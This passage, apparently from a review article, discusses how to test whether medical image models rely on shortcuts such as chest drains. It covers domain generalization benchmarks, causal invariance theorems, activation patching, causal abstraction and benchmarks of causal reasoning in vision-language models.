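A similar but longer-running argument concerns training methods. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods on seven image collections, each containing several domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The methods included ordinary training, which minimises average error over all the training domains, as well as group DRO and invariant risk minimization. They used the same networks and image augmentation for every method, tried 20 random choices of settings for each, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. It also beat the best previously published averages on several collections, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, although the larger networks probably contributed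 to that.

The study also showed that results depend heavily on how researchers choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish validating on held-out data from the training domains, on a training domain left out entirely, and on the test domain, which they treat as an oracle and not as a valid benchmark. In the running example, validating on held-out data from the first hospital would select a model that uses the drain rule, even if training had also produced the better model. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to avoid a shortcut therefore has to choose its settings on data where the shortcut fails, and keep a separate set of such data for the final test.

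Later work questions whether the collections were a fair test of robustness to shortcuts. By Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's own account, the domain in six of the seven changes how images look but probably gives no information about how images map to labels. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism of a satellite-image benchmark, where the test images are several years newer but don't reverse the correlations in the training data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many popular benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that this happens because the benchmarks contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation, so they can't measure robustness to shortcuts, although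 people use them for that purpose.

A benchmark's average score can hide harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of common benchmarks for images on which models that scored higher on familiar data scored lower. They found coherent subsets of such images, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. A search like this will naturally find some, so the size and coherence of the subsets matter more than their existence.

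The 2020 result holds for the shifts it tested, but a hospital worried that a model uses drains as a shortcut shouldn't rely on that result. When researchers plant a strong shortcut and measure performance on the worst group, as in the RaVL comparison, ordinary fine-tuning performs worst of the methods compared.

### When a few labels from the new site help

A hospital that adopts a model can often label a few of its own X-rays. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask whether causal knowledge still helps in that situation. They analyse linear regression with plenty of data from a source P and n_Q labelled cases from a target Q. The causal knowledge is a collection 𝓘 of feature sets, any of which might have the same relation to the outcome in P and Q. For each set, they train one candidate model on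 the source data.

Their example is predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The populations differ in skin tone, which changes how one of the symptoms appears. Nobody knows whether the other symptom is affected. The cautious candidate uses only the causes. The second candidate also uses the doubtful symptom, which makes it better if that symptom is stable across the populations, but unreliable otherwise.

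The labelled target cases have to decide between them, and whether they can depends on the margin Δ, the difference in expected squared error on the target between a candidate and the best one. Leaving constants aside, causal knowledge helps if

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log|\mathcal{I}|}{n_Q}$$

provided that the source data are plentiful and the inputs don't differ too wildly between the two places. Kostin and colleagues also prove that below this level no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates. A margin of 0.01 thus calls for labelled cases in the order of 100. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases may need a margin nearer to 1/√n_Q, which would mean something like 10,000. In linear causal models, large shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new site is very different.

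By analogy, the two candidates for pneumothorax could be a model that uses only the lung edge and the combined model. In an emergency department without drains, their mean squared errors would be 0.106 and 0.210, a large enough difference that a few dozen labelled X-rays might be enough to choose the lung-edge model. At a hospital with the original routine, the errors would be 0.106 and 0.049, and requiring invariance would reduce accuracy because the drain is still informative there. Kostin and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why ordinary training so often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The other is that the available source data usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features.

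But the combined model's accuracy at such a hospital comes from treated patients, whose diagnoses the doctors already know. Squared error on the target population gives every patient equal weight, so the hospital should define that population as the patients it wants the model to diagnose.

### Robust agents and causal models

The best argument that robustness requires causal knowledge is a theorem about far larger sets of shifts than the handful of new domains in the results so far. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that sees some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

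The theorem assumes that a causal graph with probabilities describes the environment, that the decision doesn't affect the environment, and that no single decision rule is best for every distribution of the variables. The shifts are local interventions, which replace each value of a variable according to a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, and mixtures, which apply different local interventions with chosen probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Under these conditions, in all but a vanishingly rare set of environments, the optimal decisions for every mixture determine the causal graph and its probabilities over all variables that affect the utility, including those that affect it through what the agent sees. If the decisions have a small regret, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model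 is enough to find good decisions after any such shift.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose the lung edge looks collapsed in 88% of patients with pneumothorax and 12% of those without. If someone gradually lowers the disease rate, an optimal agent will stop diagnosing pneumothorax from this sign once the rate falls below 12%. That threshold shows that the sign is 7.3 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the rest of the model.

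Data from two hospitals reveal much less. If half the patients have pneumothorax at one hospital and a tenth have it at the other, the optimal agent diagnoses it from a collapsed-looking edge at the first but not at the second. Those decisions show only that the sign is between 1 and 9 times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, and this ratio is a single quantity. The graph has five variables (ward, pneumothorax, lung edge, drain and marker), and each can be treated as having two values. An intervention can apply any of four rules to each variable (leave it, swap it, always yes, always no), which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and the theorem also requires every mixture of them. Some of these interventions produce cases that never occur, such as healthy lungs that look collapsed and collapsed lungs that look healthy. Three or four hospitals provide only three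 or four points in this space, and they weren't chosen to be informative.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, as a treatment decision would. This removes one assumption, but the theorem still doesn't apply to tests at only a few sites.

The lung-edge rule shows why the size of the set matters. Its accuracy stays at 88% however drains are distributed, so it would pass every test in which only drains vary. Yet it would make the same decisions if drains caused lungs to collapse. It would fail under interventions on the lung edge itself. The theorem includes these interventions, but hospitals can't supply them.

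### What a failure or a success supports

A failure on a shift test is always a reason not to use the model unchanged at that site. It is evidence of a shortcut only if, among patients whose collapses are similar in size, accuracy falls when the presence of a drain doesn't match the presence of disease and holds up when it does. Even then, the model may be responding to something that often appears with drains, such as other intensive care tubes, rather than to the drains themselves. Editing the drains in the images is the way to tell which.

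How informative a good result is depends on the site. The drain rule would also be accurate at a hospital with the original routine, so good accuracy there does not rule out that rule. Good accuracy on several hundred untreated collapses, and on re-expanded lungs with drains still in place, supports the claim that drains seldom decide the model's diagnoses in patients like these. It does not show whether drains still affect the scores, or how the model would respond to hospital markers or a new type of drain if neither varied in the test. It is also not evidence of causal knowledge, because the lung-edge rule would do equally well and contains no information about how removing the drain affects a patient.

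## Testing the model's internal features and its causal knowledge

Testing a model on edited images and new patients shows how its answers change, but not how it computes them or what knowledge of the domain it contains. Claims about mediation and causal knowledge therefore need other tests. To test mediation, the analyst has to examine the network's internal features.

### Heat maps and probes

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's prediction. Yang and colleagues, for example, show Grad-CAM maps in which the highlighted area misses the bird, and they also report large differences in CLIP's accuracy between backgrounds. The differences in accuracy are the stronger evidence, because a heat map shows a location but doesn't identify which feature there the model used. A chest drain can run close to the lung edge, so a map that highlights that part of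 the chest can't show which of the two the model used.

Some heat maps don't even depend on the model's answer. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, studied vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. An additional class token gathers information for the final classification. If h is the class token and F_k the token of patch k, the relevance of that patch is

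$$r_k = \frac{e^{\cos(h,F_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h,F_j)}}$$

A ViT classified breast ultrasound images reliably, although its most relevant patches lay outside the lesion. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses background shortcuts. However, the relevance formula measures only similarity and ignores the final classification layer, so two classifiers that gave opposite answers from the same tokens would have identical relevance maps. Tokens also exchange information from layer to layer, so a token at a background position may hold information about the lesion.

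Probes show that a model's features contain information about a drain or a lung edge, but not that the model's answer depends on that information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the features and see whether the answer changes.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching changes the output, or activation, of one component, such as a layer, a token or an attention head. To test whether a component carries the effect of a drain, the analyst can take these steps:

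1. Run the model on an X-ray with a collapsed lung and a drain, and store the activations.
2. Run it on an edited version without the drain, and record the answer.
3. Run it on the edited version again, but replace the component's activation with the one stored in step 1. Later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare this answer with the one from step 2.

The combined model from the background section scores the two images at 99.2% and 43.6%. In log-odds, these are 4.88 and −0.26, so the total effect of the drain is 5.14. Suppose the patch raises the log-odds to 3.34. The component's indirect effect is then 3.60, or 70% of the total. On the probability scale, the component would seem to carry 95% of the effect, because the patched probability is 96.6%. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this distortion by using the difference between the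 scores of the right and wrong answers before the model turns them into probabilities.

The analyst should also copy activations the other way, from the no-drain run into the drain run. If two components each carry the drain signal and later layers respond fully to either one, copying one component's activations into the no-drain run restores the whole effect, but replacing only one component's activations in the drain run changes nothing.

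This experiment concerns the spurious feature. Showing that an internal variable carries information about the lung edge to the diagnosis requires two X-rays that differ only in the lung edge. The hallucination study adds random noise to all the visual tokens. This reveals where visual information passes through the model but can't separate the drain from the lung edge, because the noise destroys both. *V-SEAM* (2025) changes particular objects, attributes or relations in the image before patching, which is closer to what a test of drains needs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that every component and position needs its own run, so a thorough search takes a lot of computation.

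Patching and probing can disagree in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a ViT to count black shapes until it got every test image right, then made pairs of images with different numbers of shapes. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the tokens of shapes that appeared in both images, but copying such a token from one image to the other could change the model's answer to the first image's count. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying these tokens had no effect. The class token also contained the count by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang suggest that the class token may still be receiving new information from other tokens in the middle layers.

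The experiment used only 20 pairs of synthetic images, and patching often moved the answer only part of the way. Even so, the results suggest that when a hospital probes its model for the lung edge, a poor result doesn't prove that the diagnosis ignores the edge.

### Matching a network to a causal graph

Mediation also requires a component to play a particular role, and a single patch can't establish that. Atticus Geiger and co-authors developed causal abstraction to test such roles. The analyst writes a small causal model, for example, in which the image determines whether the lung edge looks collapsed, and that variable alone determines the diagnosis. The analyst then proposes which of the network's activations correspond to that variable.

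*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) tests the proposal with interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have for another input. For example, the base image might show a healthy lung and the source image a collapsed one. Setting the lung-edge variable to its source value makes the small model answer "pneumothorax". The network should give the same answer when it processes the base image with the proposed activations copied from the source run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the small model and the network agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that at 100% the small model exactly abstracts the network, and that lower values indicate an approximate match.

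The accuracy depends heavily on the choice of images. Suppose a network follows the drain rule, and the analyst mistakes the activations that represent the drain for the lung-edge variable. If the source images were drawn at random from the invented hospital, the accuracy would be 82%, because the drain and the appearance of the lung edge agree in 823 of the 1,000 X-rays. It would be 0% if the analyst used only sources in which they conflict. Using the same image as base and source does not test what the activations represent, because it measures only ordinary agreement between the outputs, as *Causal Abstraction* notes.

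Even exact agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026). A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own block of activations. In the X-ray example, the drain and the lung edge would need separate blocks, so that an analyst could change one without changing the other.

Developers can also train for such a match. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) adds agreement under interchange interventions to the training objective, and *CAuSE* (2025) uses this kind of training to explain classifiers that take both images and text.

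### Can a search find a match too easily?

A variable may be spread across many neurons, so analysts often learn a map that rearranges the activations before they swap part of them. The usual map is linear, such as a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that solves the task matches every network that solves it. A match therefore no longer shows which algorithm the network uses. One of the assumptions is that the network's layers keep all the information about the input.

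In their experiments, they even found matches in networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The small causal model had a variable for the order of the names. With flexible maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% in language models with random weights and was also high in two trained models that had failed to learn the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained version of a larger model.

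An untrained network has not learned to track the order of names, so the flexible map must have supplied much of the computation. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples, so an ordinary train–test split doesn't remove the problem. They compare the problem to an older dispute about probes, in which a sufficiently complex probe may learn the task itself instead of reading out what the network uses.

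Restricting the search to linear maps helps, but researchers disagree about whether the restriction is justified. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, although a network can encode a concept without using it. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some of them link causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the proposed variable. In one language task, for example, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

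For X-rays, a map could similarly build a false lung-edge variable from drain activations. An analyst can guard against this by using source images in which the two cues conflict, and by repeating the search on a network with random weights. If accuracy is similar on the random network, the match is little evidence of what the trained model has learned.

### An attention head that responds to text on X-rays

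Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched inside ViT-Base/16, an image-only model pretrained on ordinary photographs, for a shortcut much like the hospital marker. Each of the model's 144 attention heads assigns weights that control how much information a token takes from the others. On one X-ray with text in the top-left corner, head L8H10 assigned 34.6% of the class token's attention to a single patch containing the text. No other head assigned more than 12.4% to any single patch.

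They then examined 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. In 123 of them (62%), which they called "spurious", L8H10 gave the top-left corner more than twice the average weight of the centre. Replacing the corner text with texture from the surrounding area raised the weight on the lungs by an average factor of 1.52 in the spurious images and left it almost unchanged (0.99) in the others. The contents of the corner therefore affect the head. They also found the same behaviour in 79% of 200 X-rays from another collection, and similar heads in two other ViTs.

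To test whether the head affects diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi set its output to zero in a ViT already fine-tuned to sort X-rays into five classes. They also removed it together with two other heads with unusually focused attention. The table shows how many predictions changed.

| Heads removed | "Spurious" images | Other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
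| L8H10 and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

In a second fine-tuned classifier, removing L8H10 changed only 0.5% of predictions.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the text signal, so the others make up for the loss of a few. They also conclude that tests of a model's outputs can't detect this shortcut. But the results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that the text hardly affects the diagnosis. Replacing the text showed that it influences the head's attention, but this doesn't show that the head influences the answer. The paper doesn't report whether replacing the text changed any diagnosis, which would have been the most direct test. If any diagnosis did change, the classifier would be using the text through components the study didn't find, and a test of outputs would have detected the shortcut.

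The comparison is also too small to detect modest effects, since removing L8H10 changed six predictions in one group and four in the other. The experiment didn't test removing randomly chosen heads, which might change just as many predictions.

The evidence about fine-tuning is limited too. After fine-tuning all the layers on 200 images, the share of "spurious" images rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may strengthen the shortcut, but the average ratio of corner attention to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The head responded to corners before it was trained on any X-rays, so it may respond to small, high-contrast details in general.

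### What researchers have tested inside vision-language models

Very few published studies trace a causal feature and a shortcut through a VLM fine-tuned on domain data. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most patching studies concern text-only models. The closest medical example is *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025). A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. A language model then describes each feature based on samples of the radiology model's prompts and outputs and how active the feature was. This description explains when a feature is active, so on its own it has the same limitation as a probe.

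There is more evidence on CLIP without domain fine-tuning, mostly from the Waterbirds images. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) identified attention heads that specialise in particular properties. Setting their direct contributions to zero weakened the link between the background and the predicted bird. In each of several models, *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) selected ten components associated with location but not with birds. Replacing each component with its average over the dataset raised both worst-group and average accuracy in every model. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) removed concepts related to land, such as "bamboo", and accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 48% to 60%.

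These interventions are better evidence than heat maps, because changing the internal features improved the answers where the shortcut had caused errors. However, *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) warns that removing a whole head can erase knowledge of the background itself, when the aim is to remove only the background's association with the bird. It therefore also tests whether the model can still identify both the bird and the background, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". A hospital that removed drain components would similarly need to check that the model could still recognise drains.

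### Reasoning about simple physical systems

Researchers test a model's causal knowledge by asking it questions about a system instead of changing the model's internal features. In *CausalVLBench*, Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu (2025) tested nine VLMs on three systems with four variables each. The systems are a pendulum whose shadow depends on its angle and the position of a light, a leaking glass of water with a ball in it, and a robot arm that switches on coloured lights.

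The benchmark has three tasks. In structure inference, the model sees an image and answers whether each variable directly causes each of the others. In intervention target prediction, it receives the causal graph and images from before and after a change, and names the variable that changed first. In counterfactual prediction, it receives an image, the graph and the current values, and predicts all four values after somebody sets one of them. The table gives accuracies in percent for prompts without worked examples. The baseline is the score for answering "no" to every question in structure inference, or for guessing at random in intervention target prediction.

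| Task and system | Baseline | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, pendulum | 66.7 | 89.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Structure, water | 75.0 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 91.6 |
| Structure, robot arm | 58.3 | 62.4 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Target, pendulum | 25.0 | 26.2 | 44.3 | 39.4 |
| Target, water | 33.3 | 43.1 | 48.4 | 37.6 |
| Target, robot arm | 25.0 | 39.4 | 32.1 | 10.5 |
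| Counterfactual, pendulum | – | 84.1 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Counterfactual, water | – | 83.4 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Counterfactual, robot arm | – | 94.9 | 99.1 | 97.0 |

The structure scores are less impressive than they look. On all three systems, three of the nine models scored exactly what a model would get by always answering "no". Every image of a system has the same causal graph, so each score covers only 12 different questions. The perfect scores on the pendulum may come from general knowledge about shadows, which a model could have learned from text.

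Naming the intervention was much harder. Several models named the same variable most of the time, often the light in the pendulum images. Worked examples lowered most models' scores, but Gemini with eight examples reached 47.4% on the pendulum, 55.7% on the water and 66.1% on the robot arm.

Komanduri and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual scores are inflated because a model can copy most of the values it was given. Qwen2.5-VL scored 100% on questions that changed the length of the pendulum's shadow, which affects no other variable. It scored 64.7% on questions that changed the pendulum's angle, which should also change the shadow. A model that updated only the angle would get at least 50% on those questions.

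### Counterfactual questions about real videos

*DMC-CF* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 1,614 short videos of real events. Annotators wrote 5,317 counterfactual questions, which were converted to yes-or-no form. For a video of a block sliding to a stop on a wooden board, a question might be what would happen if the board were perfectly smooth. An automated procedure then used causal graphs to produce about 10,000 more questions, some with a second assumption, such as an obstacle in the block's path.

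| Model | One assumption, "yes" | One assumption, "no" | Two assumptions, "yes" | Two assumptions, "no" | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 73.7% | 53.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 84.4% | 80.2% | 71.0% | 39.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude 4 | 72.6% | 85.0% | 69.9% | 46.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.9% | 90.5% | 61.2% | 49.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 42.8% | 92.4% | 28.5% | 68.1% | 61.5% |

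Qwen3-VL Instruct had the highest accuracy on both kinds of "no" question but the lowest on both kinds of "yes" question. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model often answers "no" when an assumption conflicts with the video. Across all questions with two assumptions, its accuracy was 48.4%, slightly worse than guessing.

Every model did worse with two assumptions, but faulty answer keys may explain part of the drop. A multimodal model built the causal graphs and wrote the second assumptions, and the answers follow from those graphs. Human reviewers checked 50 of the "no" questions for reliance on the video and for irrelevant content, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone checked that the answers were right. The models also received different inputs. Gemini and Qwen processed whole videos, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 received one frame every two seconds, or only about five frames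 for an average clip.

Neither benchmark tests medical images or models fine-tuned for one domain. Their results show that a model that answers simple causal questions well may still answer poorly when a change has further consequences. A hospital would have to test a model for this weakness with questions about its own patients.

### Causal knowledge and causal features can come apart

A VLM can make correct statements about chest drains that it learned from medical text and still diagnose pneumothorax from the presence of a drain in the image. Komanduri and colleagues cite a conjecture that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts without reasoning causally. But even a model that reasons well might not use that reasoning when asked for a diagnosis.

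A model can also rely on a causal feature without having causal knowledge. For example, the lung-edge rule uses the causal feature but can't predict the effect of any treatment. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only agents that adapt to a far larger range of interventions.

An analyst can ask a VLM whether its diagnosis would change if the tube were erased from the image, then erase the tube and run the model again. If the model answers "no" but its diagnosis changes, its description of its own behaviour is wrong, even if its statements about medicine are accurate.

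Causal knowledge can even support the shortcut. Someone who knows that doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs can reasonably infer from a drain that the patient probably had a collapsed lung. To avoid the shortcut, the model must also account for the fact that the diagnosis is meant for untreated patients.
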